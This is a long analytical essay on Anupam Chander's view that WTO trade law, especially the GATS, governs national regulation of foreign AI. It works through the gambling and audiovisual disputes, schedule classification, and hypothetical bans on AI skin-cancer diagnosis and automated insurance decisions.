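# Anupam Chander on artificial intelligence and international trade law

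## Chander's thesis and the trade rules it rests on

International trade law consists mostly of treaties in which governments promise to limit barriers to each other's goods and services. The World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties have the widest reach. Governments finished negotiating them in the early 1990s, before companies made much use of artificial intelligence. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that they still apply to AI, and that governments that want to regulate AI can accept this.

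Chander (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, defends three claims. First, governments should regulate foreign AI so that a system run from abroad has to meet the laws and conditions of the place where people use it, which Chander calls "locally responsible" AI. Second, WTO law already applies to such regulation, although no WTO agreement mentions AI. Third, WTO law allows legitimate rules, by which Chander means non-protectionist ones, but restrains rules that shield domestic firms from competition. The third claim raises most of the difficulty, because regulating foreign AI will often burden foreign companies, and trade treaties exist to limit such burdens.

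Chander has held Georgetown's Scott K. Ginsburg chair in law and technology since 2021. Georgetown Law describes him as an expert on the global regulation of new technologies. He previously taught at the University of California, Davis. Before entering academia, he spent nearly five years at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in New York and Hong Kong, working on international transactions for governments and companies. Georgetown Law's 2025 publication list contains two works directly about AI and trade, the chapter and a 2021 review, written with Noelle Wurst, of the essays that Peng, Lin and Streinz collected in *Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law*. Most of his other writing on trade concerns the internet, privacy and the movement of data, and his argument about AI grew out of that work.

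### Where the argument comes from

In his 2009 article *Trade 2.0*, Chander looked at services that cross borders electronically, from search engines to outsourced office work. In one of his cases, the Indian firm Wipro tested a radiology service in which doctors in Bangalore read scans for Massachusetts General Hospital, with access to the patient's earlier images and history. Wipro could not attract US-licensed radiologists to Bangalore, so an American radiologist had to make the final reading. Even that arrangement caused a public furor, and Wipro retreated.

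Chander took two worries from cases like this. A country might keep foreign suppliers out merely because they provide their services remotely. Suppliers might also base themselves in a lightly regulated country and serve the whole world from there. Chander did not think citizens should have to accept this, writing that "the importing of services should not require us to import law as well."

Chander proposed technological neutrality to counter exclusion. Under this principle, regulators should judge a service under the same legal regime online as offline. An online supplier should have to meet the regulator's goals about as reliably as offline suppliers do, but no more so. Since casinos let in some underage gamblers, regulators should not ban a gambling website for letting in about as many. He proposed "glocalization" to counter evasion, meaning that a global service should follow the law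 of the place where people consume it, so long as that law is consistent with international law. Locally responsible AI applies recognisably the same idea to machine decisions instead of websites.

In *The Electronic Silk Road*, Chander (2013) expanded the article into a book and summarized the balance as a rule, "harmonization where possible, glocalization where necessary." Eight years later, the AI chapter quotes the book's premise that if tribunals read treaty commitments "in a dynamic form," then "the treaty can take account of changing technologies."

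Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2013), by a writer who favours light regulation, argued that neutrality leaves open how strict the rules should be. A government can treat old and new suppliers alike by tightening the rules on the newcomer or by loosening them on the incumbent. The reviewer wanted loosening but expected most governments to tighten. The reviewer also noted that Chander credits the growth of American internet companies partly to laws that gave them special immunities, which is hardly neutral treatment. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it does less damage to the trade argument, because WTO law lets each country choose its own level of protection and regulates only how the country reaches it.

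### What the GATS covers

The relevant WTO treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since January 1995. It applies to "measures by Members affecting trade in services". A measure can be a law, a regulation, an administrative decision or any other official act, at any level of government. Steger (2003), in *3.13 GATS*, a training module for the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, also counts the rules on qualifications and licensing that professional bodies adopt under powers delegated by a government. The treaty does not cover the decisions of purely private companies, or services that a government supplies neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers, such as policing.

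The treaty never defines "service" itself. (*The Economist*'s quip, which Chander likes to repeat, is that a service is anything you can buy but can't drop on your foot.) It does define trade in services, by four "modes of supply". An accountant can illustrate all of them:

- Mode 1, cross-border supply: the accountant stays at home and emails the finished accounts to a client abroad.
- Mode 2, consumption abroad: the client travels to the accountant's country and buys the service there.
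- Mode 3, commercial presence: the accountant's firm opens an office in the client's country.
- Mode 4, presence of natural persons: the accountant travels to the client.

The modes matter because governments make commitments on each one separately. Every member has a schedule listing the services it opens to foreigners and the conditions it attaches. *The General Agreement on Trade in Services*, the WTO's introduction (2013), explains that members have generally built their schedules from a common list of 12 sectors and some 160 subsectors, and that each member chooses which to include. A country can open accounting in mode 3 and promise nothing in mode 1. The duty not to favour one foreign country over another applies to nearly all services, whatever the schedule contains, but the two duties most important to Chander's argument, market access and national treatment, apply only where a country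 has signed up for them. For goods, by contrast, a member must treat imports no less favourably than domestic products unless an exception applies.

The market access rule (Article XVI) forbids six kinds of limit in sectors where a country has made commitments: caps on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions or assets, the number of operations or quantity of output, and the number of people employed, plus restrictions on a supplier's legal form and on foreign shareholding. The caps can breach the treaty even when they apply equally to domestic suppliers. The national treatment rule (Article XVII) forbids a country from putting foreign services and suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. A law that is worded identically for everyone can still break this rule if it denies foreigners an equal opportunity to compete.

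### The order of questions

Suppose the accountant prepares accounts by email for small companies in another country, and that country passes a law allowing only accountants with an office there to sign company accounts.

A tribunal would first ask whether the GATS applies, which the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, has called a threshold question. The GATS does apply, because a statute about who may sign accounts is a measure and it affects a service that someone supplies across a border.

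The tribunal would then check the importing country's schedule. If the schedule omits accounting, or if the country has made no commitments for mode 1, the claims about market access and national treatment fail, however protectionist the law is. They also fail if the country has listed accounting in mode 1 but reserved the right to require a local office.

If the country reserved nothing, the tribunal would ask whether the law amounts to one of the forbidden limits. The law cuts the permitted number of suppliers who work only from abroad to zero. The tribunal could also ask whether the law denies national treatment, since it requires all accountants to have a local office but local accountants already have one. The tribunal would then have to decide whether the foreign and domestic services are "like", meaning that they compete closely enough for the comparison to make sense.

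A panel would reach the general exceptions in Article XIV only after finding a breach. These cover measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, health or privacy, or to prevent fraud, among other aims. The importing country might argue that its rule is needed to prevent fraud. The accountant's side would reply that a reasonably available alternative, such as an online register of checked credentials, would give the same protection with less harm to trade. Even a necessary measure fails if the country applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade. A country that let its own citizens sign accounts from abroad, but not foreigners, would struggle to pass this test.

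Only a member government can bring any of this to the WTO, so the accountant would have to persuade her own to act. The treaty does require members to let foreign suppliers challenge administrative decisions, but through the importing country's own tribunals or procedures.

Chander learned how these steps work from a dispute between Antigua and the United States that followed them in order. Antigua had become a base for online gambling aimed at Americans, and when US prosecutors pursued the operators, its government brought the first WTO complaint about barriers to trade over the internet. The United States answered that it had never opened its gambling market, because it had excluded "sporting" from its commitment on recreational services. In 2005 the Appellate Body disagreed and found a commitment. It then held that a complete ban on remote supply operates as a "zero quota" and so breaches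 market access, and it left the national treatment claim undecided. On the exceptions, it accepted that the ban served to protect public morals and public order against organised crime, money laundering, fraud and underage gambling, and that remote gambling might call for distinctive rules. The American defence failed on one point, because US law let domestic companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on certain horse races. The United States would not fix this, and the WTO eventually allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending its protection of American intellectual property, up to the value of the lost horse-racing business.

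Chander sees some hope for online trade in this precedent, even though it apparently lets a country ban a whole class of remote services so long as it bans its own suppliers too. Antigua never showed the tribunal a workable alternative to the ban. It could have proposed independent audits, strict anti-money-laundering controls, payment methods that minors would find hard to use and tools that let addicts lock themselves out. Chander thinks a better-prepared complainant could use the "reasonably available alternative" test to remove many trade barriers.

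In his *YJIL Symposium* reply to the article, Wu (2009) doubted this, using licensing as his example. A rule that every doctor must hold a local licence treats online and offline medicine alike but still keeps most foreign doctors out. Wu could not imagine a WTO panel telling the United States that an Indian medical licence is a reasonable alternative to an American one, because the backlash would be too great. A separate GATS provision covers licensing requirements that are more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality, but it protects only what trading partners could reasonably have expected when the country made its commitment.

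Wu also objects to the premise that commitments should keep pace with technology. Governments did not necessarily write their schedules expecting tribunals to apply technological neutrality. If tribunals do so, governments can withdraw old commitments under Article XXI, compensating the affected trading partners, or be slower to make new ones. Dynamic reading might therefore produce stronger rules that cover fewer services. This worry seems to me to come too late for commitments that tribunals have already read broadly, but it still applies to any new technology that governments find alarming.

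### Why the old texts still govern

Governments could get around Wu's objection by writing new rules, but WTO members had not managed to when Burri and Chander published *What Are Digital Trade and Digital Trade Law?* (2023). Mira Burri, a law professor at Lucerne, also edited the volume that contains the AI chapter. In 1998, WTO members set up a work programme on electronic commerce and acknowledged that the internet might require changes to the rules on goods, services and intellectual property, but they gave the programme no mandate to negotiate them. Over the next two decades, members did not adapt the agreements to digital trade, and only a few rulings clarified them. Basic questions stayed open, including whether a new digital product counts as a good or a service and, if a service, which line of the schedule it belongs to.

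In 2009, Wu gave some of the reasons for the deadlock. The United States and the European Union disagreed, and neither was willing to lead. Countries with few services to export, such as Togo or Haiti, had little to gain from opening their markets and could ask for concessions elsewhere in return.

Governments that wanted digital rules wrote them with smaller groups of partners instead. Burri and Chander count 384 preferential trade agreements between 2000 and 2022, of which 167 contain provisions relevant to digital trade and 109 have a chapter on electronic commerce. Some provisions cover technical matters such as electronic signatures and paperless customs forms. The contested ones concern data. The trans-Pacific agreement of 2018 protects the free flow of data and bans requirements to store it locally, but its commitments on privacy are non-binding. The European Union makes free flow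 conditional on its own high standard of data protection, and China attaches even stricter conditions, citing national security. A few newer agreements mention AI, but only to encourage cooperation. Some WTO members have been negotiating on electronic commerce since 2019.

Chander nonetheless builds his AI argument on the WTO agreements because of their near-universal reach. He therefore has to work with wording from the early 1990s and depend on tribunals to interpret it broadly. Peng (2023), one of the editors of the book he reviewed with Wurst, agrees that WTO case law has extended the GATS to digital delivery. But she doubts that judicial interpretation is the best way to settle which digital services the old classification lists cover, and thinks governments must reform the lists.

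## Why foreign AI should be regulated, and why trade law reaches it

Chander uses the morning of an imagined office worker in Jakarta to show why a government might want to regulate foreign AI. A phone that relies on computers in Seoul wakes her, a Google computer in Singapore directs her to work, and a facial recognition system running in Shenzhen lets her into the building. Her first task is an appeal over a German housing loan, which software also running in Shenzhen has refused. Any of these systems could do harm. For instance, the loan software might discriminate by race, or the phone might listen in without permission and use what it hears to choose advertising.

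Chander acknowledges that banks and insurers made decisions about foreign customers long before AI, but he sees four differences when a machine decides. The machine lacks human judgment and empathy, though it may imitate them. Live data lets a company tailor decisions to one person in another country. A single system can make decisions on an enormous scale. And it can learn prejudice from real-world data even if nobody programmed any into it. Some people also feel that being judged by a machine attacks their dignity, and others worry about who will be accountable for the decision. Rules written for human decision-makers may not address any of these concerns.

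In 2018, President Macron announced that French regulators would work inside Facebook to see how it dealt with hate speech, and would meet its decision-makers in France, Dublin and California. Chander reasons that if France may expect Facebook's staff in California to follow French law, it may expect the same of the software that now does some of their work. He limits this to material destined for France. Without that limit, one country's speech law could govern what people in other countries read.

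### The kangaroo problem

Chander expects AI to make more mistakes when it is used abroad. Its developers may have trained it on people who behave differently from the people it is used on, so a system built to recognise threats in the United States could misread one in Myanmar. Companies also release AI before it is ready, because being first attracts press and investors, and their desire for data tempts them to offer it in more countries. Outsiders can hardly tell how good the system is, because the company has an incentive to praise it and no single user sees enough of its decisions to judge.

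Chander calls the mismatch with local conditions "AI's Kangaroo Problem", after Volvo's system for detecting large animals at first failed to recognise kangaroos because they jump. Volvo began training the system on films of kangaroos by the roadside. He also mentions a Tesla, apparently on autopilot, that hit a stopped tow truck in Russia. A news report guessed that Tesla might not have trained its cars on Russian roads.

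Two anecdotes, one of them based on a guess, are weak evidence that foreign AI generally performs worse, although AI is known to often perform poorly on people who were missing from its training data. Poor local fit is also the only one of the three reasons that is specific to foreign AI. Domestic companies rush products to market too, and their customers are no better at judging them. A regulator also can't tell from a company's nationality where its system's training data came from. A local start-up may build on a model from California, and a foreign insurer may have trained its own on decades of local claims. Regulators who worry about local fit would do better to test for it, whoever owns the system.

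Chander wants governments to insist on "locally responsible AI", though he does not list the duties this would involve. A company can obey local law and adapt to local conditions without moving its computers or staff into the country.

More training data can solve the kangaroo problem, but some local differences are about values. Liu and Lin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, cite an online experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents in China, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea gave more weight to the old than respondents in the United States and Europe did. A car could therefore detect every pedestrian and still behave in a way that many people in the importing country think is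 wrong. Such differences in values strengthen the case for local rules but also make those rules harder to check, because a tribunal can test whether a car detects kangaroos more easily than whether a country holds the values it cites.

Special scrutiny of foreign AI can also serve as protectionism. Chander warns that a government that imposes stricter transparency duties on foreign companies than on domestic ones should expect a discrimination complaint and have its justification ready. Size thresholds can discriminate less openly. Suppose a law applies only to AI providers with more than ten million users, in a country whose own providers have never had more than two million. Only foreign providers would have to comply, even though the law never mentions nationality. Such a threshold may be justified, because the largest companies affect the most people, but Chander points out that some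 of the most harmful uses of AI may come from small firms, which the threshold would exempt.

### Treaties that never mention AI

Chander answers two versions of the objection that none of this is the WTO's business. The textual version is that neither the WTO agreements nor the members' schedules mention AI, so a tribunal that applied them to AI would contradict what governments thought they were agreeing to.

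Chander replies that the GATS covers measures affecting services regardless of the technology suppliers use. The panel that first heard the Antigua gambling case took a similar view. As Peng recounts in *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, a later book chapter, the panel reasoned that a full commitment on cross-border supply lets foreign companies deliver the service by any means, including mail, telephone and the internet. A country that wants to exclude electronic delivery has to say so in its schedule. The United States appealed on other points, so the Appellate Body never reviewed this one.

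This technological neutrality is narrower than the principle of equal standards that Chander proposed in *Trade 2.0*. It concerns only what a commitment covers, so a government could accept it and still regulate online suppliers more strictly if it could justify the difference.

Chander relies most on *China – Audiovisual Products*, a case the United States brought partly over online music. China had promised to let joint ventures with foreign partners distribute sound recordings, but it barred foreign-invested companies from distributing them electronically. China argued that online music had become an established business only after China joined the WTO in 2001, and that a tribunal could not add a commitment to cover it afterwards. The United States called electronic distribution a new way of delivering an existing service. It said that if China were right, governments would have to renegotiate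 their commitments every time technology changed.

The Appellate Body ruled against China in 2009. It found the words "sound recording" and "distribution" "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time", and noted that WTO members take on their obligations for an indefinite period. It added that if the meaning of the words were fixed at the date of signature, two countries with identical commitments could have different obligations merely because they had joined in different years.

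Chander concludes from this that a general mode 1 commitment on insurance decisions covers decisions by AI. He adds that at least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, so the schedules already include some computing services. But he notes that some of these commitments may not cover all data processing. A country that opened its market for data processing also did not necessarily open it for every service a computer can now perform.

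The ruling also supports his conclusion less firmly for AI than for music. Companies were already selling music online when China joined, and the Appellate Body doubted that using the words' 2001 meanings would have changed the result. It therefore did not have to decide how to treat a technology that would have astonished the negotiators. Peng (2012), in *Renegotiate the WTO Schedules of Commitments*, thought the ruling "brave" but necessary, and badly explained. The Appellate Body cited no GATS provision for its idea of generic terms and did not say how to tell when a term is generic enough. Peng asked whether broadly worded commitments are now "open-ended" and cover any new service.

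Peng would have based the result on technological neutrality. That principle would set a rough limit, because it extends a commitment to new ways of delivering a service but not to new services. It would cover Chander's example, since an insurer that lets software decide claims is still selling insurance. A general-purpose chatbot that drafts contracts, discusses symptoms and writes code is much harder to classify.

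A dispute about goods suggests another limit. The European Communities had promised duty-free entry for certain computer equipment, but charged 14% on flat-panel monitors that could also display signals from other sources. It argued that these products had not existed when it made the promise. As Peng reports, the panel held that a tariff commitment covers later products as long as they fit its wording. This test is more useful than asking whether a word is "generic", because it makes the tribunal look at what the government wrote. For example, according to Liu and Lin, Japan's services commitments in modes 1 and 2 allow foreign legal advice only from a "natural person" who is a qualified lawyer. Software is not a natural person, so even a tribunal that reads commitments dynamically could not extend these to software.

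Where the wording is broad, dynamic reading does bind governments to openings they never foresaw, some of them large. In the negotiations of the early 1990s, governments thought cross-border supply (mode 1) insignificant or even irrelevant for most services, so they were more generous in opening it. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* reports that about 30% of members' market access commitments in mode 1 have no limitations, compared with 15% in mode 3. Much of today's AI arrives through mode 1. That is a good reason to give governments latitude when they justify their rules, but not to exempt AI from the treaty, because an exemption for whatever negotiators failed to imagine would shrink every old commitment as technology advanced. In the music case, China argued that the meaning of commitments was fixed when they were made, but it dropped that argument when it became the exporter. In 2020,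 after the Trump administration moved against TikTok and WeChat, China maintained that American commitments on advertising, telecommunications and other services covered both apps.

### AI as a method

The sceptic's other objection is that AI is merely a method. Under trade law, it doesn't matter whether an individual or a committee made a company's decision, so the sceptic argues that it shouldn't matter whether a machine did. Trade lawyers already debate this problem for goods, under the heading of "process and production methods". A ban on selling fish below a certain size concerns the product, while a ban on landing fish caught with driftnets concerns the method. If the fish themselves are the same, the importing country may have no right to inquire into how they were caught.

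Chander replies that regulators of services routinely look at methods, because they often cannot inspect the service itself. A client who receives a set of accounts cannot easily see whether the accountant followed standard protocols, so governments license accountants, and clients look for a well-known firm or a widely accepted method. Chander sees demands for explainable AI as similar, since a person who knows how a system reached its decision has a better chance of challenging it. He adapts a scheme from the trade scholar Steve Charnovitz that gives three reasons a government might treat a foreign supplier differently. These are how the supplier produced the service (a rule that software must explain its refusals), the law it works under at home (a ban on AI from countries without a privacy statute) and its own characteristics (a rule that only licensed doctors may diagnose).

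All this shows that governments may regulate how companies produce a service, but it does not directly answer the sceptic's claim that trade law does not apply when they do. The GATS applies because it broadly covers measures that affect trade in services. A ban on AI in insurance affects that trade because it affects foreign insurers that use AI, even though it regulates only their methods.

The method becomes important later, when a tribunal has to decide whether an AI service and a human one are "like". Chander found no case law on this. In the gambling dispute, the United States argued that an online casino differs from a real one because an algorithm produces the results, but the tribunals never ruled on that argument. Chander's two replies are in some tension. He needs the technology not to matter in order to fit AI into old commitments, but he needs it to matter a great deal in order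 to let governments regulate AI as such. The positions are compatible, because what a country promised to open is a separate question from how it may regulate what it opened. But a complainant could use the first against the second, by asking why a government may ban insurance decisions by software if they are the same service as insurance decisions by clerks.

### AI inside a product

Both replies treat AI as a service, but Volvo's animal detector came inside a car, which is a good. This matters legally because national treatment is automatic for goods but not for services. A diagnostic program could therefore receive more protection inside an imported scanner than as an online service.

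In an early draft, *Robots, the Internet of Things*, Chander thought that robots and connected devices were making the distinction between goods and services obsolete. In *The Internet of Things*, Chander (2019) took a more usable position, arguing that connected devices are both goods and services, so several sets of WTO rules can apply to them. He also observed that governments were already acting against foreign suppliers because of their devices' digital features, not the hardware. For AI, this means that a government cannot avoid the rules on goods by calling a device a service, or vice versa.

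The Appellate Body had already taken a step towards this in *China – Audiovisual Products*, where it held that restrictions on film content also regulated who could import goods, because the films arrived on physical carriers. Roessler, in *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, discusses a question other commentators had asked about the ruling, which is whether a paper lottery ticket is automatically a good or just part of a gambling service. Liu and Lin similarly question whether robot lawyers are goods, since their value lies in the advice and not in the casing. They also argue that if a state made such a robot a legal person and it travelled abroad to advise clients, it would fit none of the four modes of supply, since mode 4 covers only natural persons and mode 3 usually involves a local establishment. This problem is remote for now, and a company that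 sells AI legal advice over the internet is engaged in ordinary cross-border trade.

Self-driving cars are a more pressing case. Liu and Lin imagine that China allows their sale only if the software spares the old before the young. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade could apply to this rule, since it covers product characteristics and related production methods. A tribunal would ask whether cars with different moral settings are "like products", which would depend partly on what Chinese buyers think of them. It might also ask whether China had a less restrictive alternative, such as compulsory insurance or a label certifying that a car protects the elderly. Insurance could pay for damaged property but not replace a life, and somebody would have to decide which cars deserve the label.

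Liu and Lin doubt that WTO judges can settle such questions without damaging trust in the system. They want trade law to defer more to local values, and they want governments to experiment, often in small groups. This fits well with locally responsible AI, but they are warier of common rules than Chander is. Chander suggests that internationally agreed frameworks for responsible AI might protect national goals while keeping trade open. Liu and Lin point out that the agreement on technical barriers can turn voluntary international standards, many of them from private bodies, into binding obligations. They also expect the states with the strongest technology and the best data to dominate. Trade obligations could then hold a country that imports most of its AI to standards that the exporters wrote.

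## Two worked cases: AI medical diagnosis and AI insurance decisions

Chander tests his argument on two imaginary disputes. In one, a country's ban on unlicensed diagnosis keeps out foreign medical AI. In the other, a country bars insurers from letting software make coverage decisions. Both laws apply equally to domestic and foreign companies.

### The skin-cancer app

Suppose a foreign company offers a smartphone app that assesses from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The importing country allows only licensed practitioners to diagnose. It has no procedure for licensing software, so it interprets the law as a ban on all AI diagnosis. The country has never opened its medical services to foreigners, but it has promised full market access and national treatment for data processing. Chander asks whether the company's government could use that promise to challenge the ban.

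The answer depends on how a tribunal classifies the app. Many WTO members described the services in their schedules with codes from the provisional 1991 version of the United Nations' Central Product Classification (CPC). The UN has revised the CPC several times since, but the revisions are not part of WTO law. Human health services have the code 931, data processing 843 and database services 844. A service can have only one place in a schedule, so the tribunal has to choose one of these codes, even though the app might seem to fit all three because it processes an image and may draw on a large database.

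The WTO's Appellate Body relied on such codes to find that the United States had opened its gambling market to Antigua. The American entry on recreational services had no codes and did not mention gambling, but its wording closely followed a standard list whose entries correspond to CPC codes. The CPC puts gambling under "other recreational services" and not under "sporting services", which the United States had excluded. The Appellate Body added that a broad category includes everything under it unless the schedule indicates otherwise. A country that committed to all of CPC 931 would therefore open both general and specialised medicine, and would have to write in an exception to keep AI out.

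Chander cites two CPC rules for choosing between categories. A more specific description takes priority over a more general one. If that does not decide the matter, a service that combines several others is classified under the one that gives it its essential character. Chander assumes that "medical diagnostic service" is more specific than "data processing service", which puts the app under 931. The essential-character rule gives the same result, because users want to know whether they have cancer and care about the data processing only as a way to find out.

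The WTO panel in *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012), a dispute over the networks that process card payments, was less willing to start from the specificity rule. The United States relied on China's commitment on "all payment and money transmission services", which mentioned credit and debit cards. China wanted the panel to look first at the settlement and clearing of financial assets such as securities, because it had made no commitment there and considered that description more specific. The panel refused because it thought it "incongruous" to begin with a category that the United States had not relied on and that was missing from China's schedule, and because it could not tell which description was more specific without a detailed examination. Chander takes this as doubt about the specificity rule, but the panel decided only where to begin and left itself free to consider the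 other category later.

The panel also asked whether card payment services were one service or several. It found that the steps, such as approving a transaction and calculating what each bank owes, could each be a separate service. But no step alone completes a payment, so together they form an "integrated service", even if different companies supply different steps. Chander infers that a tribunal should use the category that describes the whole. The app as a whole provides a diagnosis, since no single processing step shows a patient whether the lesion is cancerous.

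If a tribunal followed the panel's order, it would start with the words "data processing", because the complainant relies on them. That gives the company a small advantage. But China's commitment named credit and debit cards, while "data processing" does not mention medicine, so a tribunal would hesitate to find that a country had opened its medical market through an entry on computing. Chander thinks the commitment would probably protect only the data processing itself. The company might still benefit by selling its analysis to local doctors who make the diagnosis themselves. It would then have a better claim to be supplying data processing, and the licensing law might not apply to it.

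### Whether a health commitment includes the AI

Now suppose the country has opened medical services but not data processing. Chander thinks the commitment on medical services also covers the data processing they involve. Otherwise the country could open its market for diagnosis and then require foreign providers to use domestic AI, and enough such requirements would undo most of the commitment.

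This is sensible, but it fits poorly with the document Chander cites. Under the WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments* (2001), a commitment on one service gives its supplier no right to supply uncommitted services that are inputs to it. Chander reads this rule as applying only when the supplier uses the inputs for some other purpose, but the sentence in the *Guidelines* contains no such limit.

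His conclusion could still hold on narrower grounds. The guideline concerns the supply of inputs, and a company that runs its own model supplies its customers only with a diagnosis. A software firm that sells a diagnostic model to foreign hospitals has a weaker case, because it supplies the input separately. A rule that forced foreign providers to use domestic AI might also breach national treatment for diagnosis itself if it made it harder for them to compete, regardless of what the country had promised about data processing.

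The guidelines also have limited authority. Their introduction includes a disclaimer that they are not a legal interpretation of the GATS. Governments drafted the older schedules under a 1993 version, which the Appellate Body used in the gambling dispute only as preparatory work, to resolve an ambiguity in the schedule.

### The ban on automated insurance decisions

Chander's imagined insurance law would ban automated decisions even for customers who were happy for software to decide. This makes it stricter than Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Chander assumes that domestic insurers mostly rely on staff while foreign ones tend to use AI, so the ban mainly burdens foreign insurers. He also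 assumes that the country has made commitments only for insurers with a local establishment (mode 3), because governments are often reluctant to let financial companies serve local customers from abroad.

The foreign insurers' government could first claim that the ban is a "zero quota", like the American ban on remote gambling. In the gambling case, the United States objected that its laws contained no numbers, but the Appellate Body replied that zero is a quantity. It also cited the 1993 guidelines, which listed nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a limit "equivalent to zero quota". Chander suggests that a tribunal might treat a ban on AI decisions like the gambling ban.

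The government could also claim a breach of national treatment, since domestic insurers can carry on as before while foreign ones have to reorganise. A rule can breach national treatment even if its wording is the same for domestic and foreign suppliers. The 2001 guidelines give the example of a licence that requires prior residence, a condition foreigners are less likely to meet.

For this claim, the complainant has to show that insurance decided by AI and insurance decided by people are "like". In *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016), a dispute over Argentina's treatment of countries that did not share tax information with it, the Appellate Body held that likeness is fundamentally about whether, and how far, services and suppliers compete. The *China – Electronic Payment Services* panel had already taken a similar view, treating services as like if they are "essentially or generally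 the same in competitive terms" (quoted in IELP Blog, *More Likeness as Competitiveness*, 2012).

People who buy motor insurance compare the price, the cover and perhaps the speed of payment, and may never learn who or what decides their claims. On those facts, the two services compete and are probably "like services". Evidence that many customers pay extra for human decisions would weigh against likeness.

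Once a tribunal finds that the services are "like", the importing country cannot answer the national treatment claim by arguing that AI insurers are harder to supervise. It has to make that argument under the exceptions, where it bears the burden of proof. The panel in the Argentine case had accepted a comparable argument about access to foreign suppliers' tax information, but the Appellate Body found this to be an error, according to the advocacy group Third World Network.

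Chander expects the country to cite privacy, public order or public morals. The privacy exception covers measures necessary to secure compliance with another law, so the country would need a privacy law that is itself consistent with the GATS. The public order exception requires "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The public morals exception has no such threshold, and the gambling panel defined public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong conduct. The argument that a machine refusing somebody insurance offends human dignity therefore fits best under public morals.

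The country then has to show that the ban is necessary. In the gambling dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body explained that a tribunal weighs the importance of the interest, the measure's contribution to it and the harm to trade. The country makes an initial case, and if the complainant proposes an alternative, the country must explain why it is not reasonably available. The country does not have to rule out every possible alternative. The proposed alternative might be theoretical, prohibitively expensive, or less protective than the level the country has chosen. The gambling panel had faulted the United States for not negotiating with Antigua, but the Appellate Body held that negotiation could not count as an alternative, because a law cannot be compared with talks whose outcome is unknown.

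Chander suggests that the complainant could point to Germany, which lets insurers automate decisions but requires them to offer human review of negative ones. This is a much better alternative because Germany already applies it. Whether it protects people as well as the ban does depends on the ban's aim. If the aim is to correct wrongful refusals, human review should catch many of them, provided that customers ask for it and reviewers do more than endorse the software's answer. But the German rule would not achieve the aim of preventing machines from refusing people at all, because it permits the refusal and offers a remedy afterwards.

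The country could therefore improve its chances by describing its aim as the protection of dignity. But the Appellate Body treats necessity as an objective question, and a tribunal may examine how the measure works rather than rely on the government's description. The imagined ban covers approvals as well as refusals, and it is hard to see how software offends anyone's dignity by approving a claim. A ban limited to automated refusals would be easier to defend. The country would also struggle to explain why insurance is different if it let banks refuse loans by software.

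### Rules that Chander passes over

Chander does not ask whether a ban on a method is a quota. The American laws stopped companies from supplying remote bets, but under the insurance ban, insurers can use staff to decide claims, and the same number of companies can sell the same number of policies. The treaty supports this distinction. A footnote excludes measures that "limit inputs" from the rule on output quotas, and software that decides claims looks like an input to insurance. Under the 2001 guidelines, the criteria for quotas also do not relate to the quality of the service. The Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative rules, but it also refused to treat every measure that has the effect of a quota as a quota.

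The gambling panel found that a full commitment in mode 1 covers every means of delivery. The complainant might cite this finding, but it concerns how a service crosses a border. The insurers in Chander's example are already in the country, and their software helps produce the service rather than deliver it. The finding would not obviously help the skin-cancer app either, if foreign doctors could obtain licences and diagnose patients online.

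The same panel found that a commitment on a sector covers every service within it, which gives the complainant a better argument. Some insurance, such as cheap cover that pays passengers within minutes of a flight delay, can hardly exist without automation. A tribunal might treat this as a distinct service and find that the ban reduces its supply to zero. The argument is much weaker for ordinary motor or home insurance.

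A later ruling also suggests caution about quotas. Chinese rules had in effect given China UnionPay an exclusive position in local-currency card payments. Hoekman and Meagher (2014) explain in *China – Electronic Payment Services* that the panel still found no monopoly or exclusive-supplier limit under the market access rule for mode 3. It upheld several of the national treatment claims instead.

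Some scholars think even the gambling ruling went too far. Regan (2007) argued in *A Gambling Paradox* that a ban that applies regardless of origin is not a quota. Irwin and Weiler (2008) pointed out in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* that a tribunal would have examined a similar rule on goods under the national treatment provision. National treatment therefore looks like the stronger claim against the insurance ban, but it depends heavily on Chander's assumption that domestic insurers avoid AI. The claim would be much weaker once several large domestic insurers automated their decisions.

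GATS Article VI, on domestic regulation, covers licensing rules that are neither quotas nor discriminatory. If the country has opened medical services, this article may matter more to the app than market access does. In sectors where it has made commitments, a country must administer its measures in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner", as the Commonwealth summarises the rule. The ban on the app comes from how officials interpret a licensing law, so the company's government could argue that rejecting every AI system without considering its accuracy is unreasonable.

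Article VI also limits overly burdensome licensing rules, but it protects only what trading partners could reasonably have expected. This condition is hard to square with dynamic interpretation, because a tribunal may read a 1994 commitment as covering AI but would still judge expectations as of 1994. Governments then expected each other to license doctors and had no reason to expect a procedure for software, so an old licensing law would probably survive a challenge. A new ban on automated insurance decisions is more vulnerable if it counts as a technical standard, although the country could reply that its partners always expected it to regulate insurers closely.

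Some governments have since gone further by agreeing on common rules for licensing, qualifications and technical standards. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* lists 70 members in this concluded initiative. One concern behind it is that unpredictable or excessively burdensome approval requirements can shut out legitimate competitors. If a country has no procedure for approving diagnostic software, developers cannot apply for approval there.

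Chander's most important omission in the insurance case is the prudential exception. He mentions prudential regulation only to explain why countries limit their commitments to mode 3. But the GATS Annex on Financial Services lets a country take measures "for prudential reasons", including the protection of policy holders, regardless of the treaty's other provisions. The text contains no necessity test, so the complainant could not defeat this defence merely by pointing to Germany.

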